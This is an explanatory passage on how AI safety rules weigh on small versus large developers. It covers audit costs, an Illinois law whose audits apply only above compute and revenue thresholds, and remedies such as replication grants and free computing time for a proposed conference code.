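Critics of detailed rules argue that large companies can afford to follow them and small ones can't. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A $1 million audit would take 0.2 percent of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue, and 10 percent at one with $10 million. Crichton and colleagues found that working through the existing guidance takes more time and expertise than many organisations have. Large companies might welcome rules that keep smaller competitors out.

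Illinois's law exempts small companies from its heaviest duties. The audits apply only to developers that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, counting their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. So far, only a handful of companies meet both conditions. OpenAI's support for the law is hard to explain as an attempt to burden smaller rivals, since the audits would apply to OpenAI and not to them.

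The exemption has a drawback, because revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new company could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a very capable model before it had sold much. It would still have to report serious safety incidents but would not need an audit. A threshold based only on the model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it would include that company, but it would also place a heavier burden on small developers.

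A conference's rules apply to university groups too, with no revenue threshold to exempt them. Navaie acknowledges that the proposed code could entrench organisations that already have computing power, evaluators and access to private models. The suggested remedies are grants for replication, shared evaluation tools, help from conferences in preparing code and data for release, and free computing time, with priority for outsiders who test other people's claims. A conference could start by helping with code and data, since a small group may have done careful work but lack an engineer to package it. Free computing time matters more for independent checking, because without it the only teams able to test a large laboratory's claims would often be its competitors.
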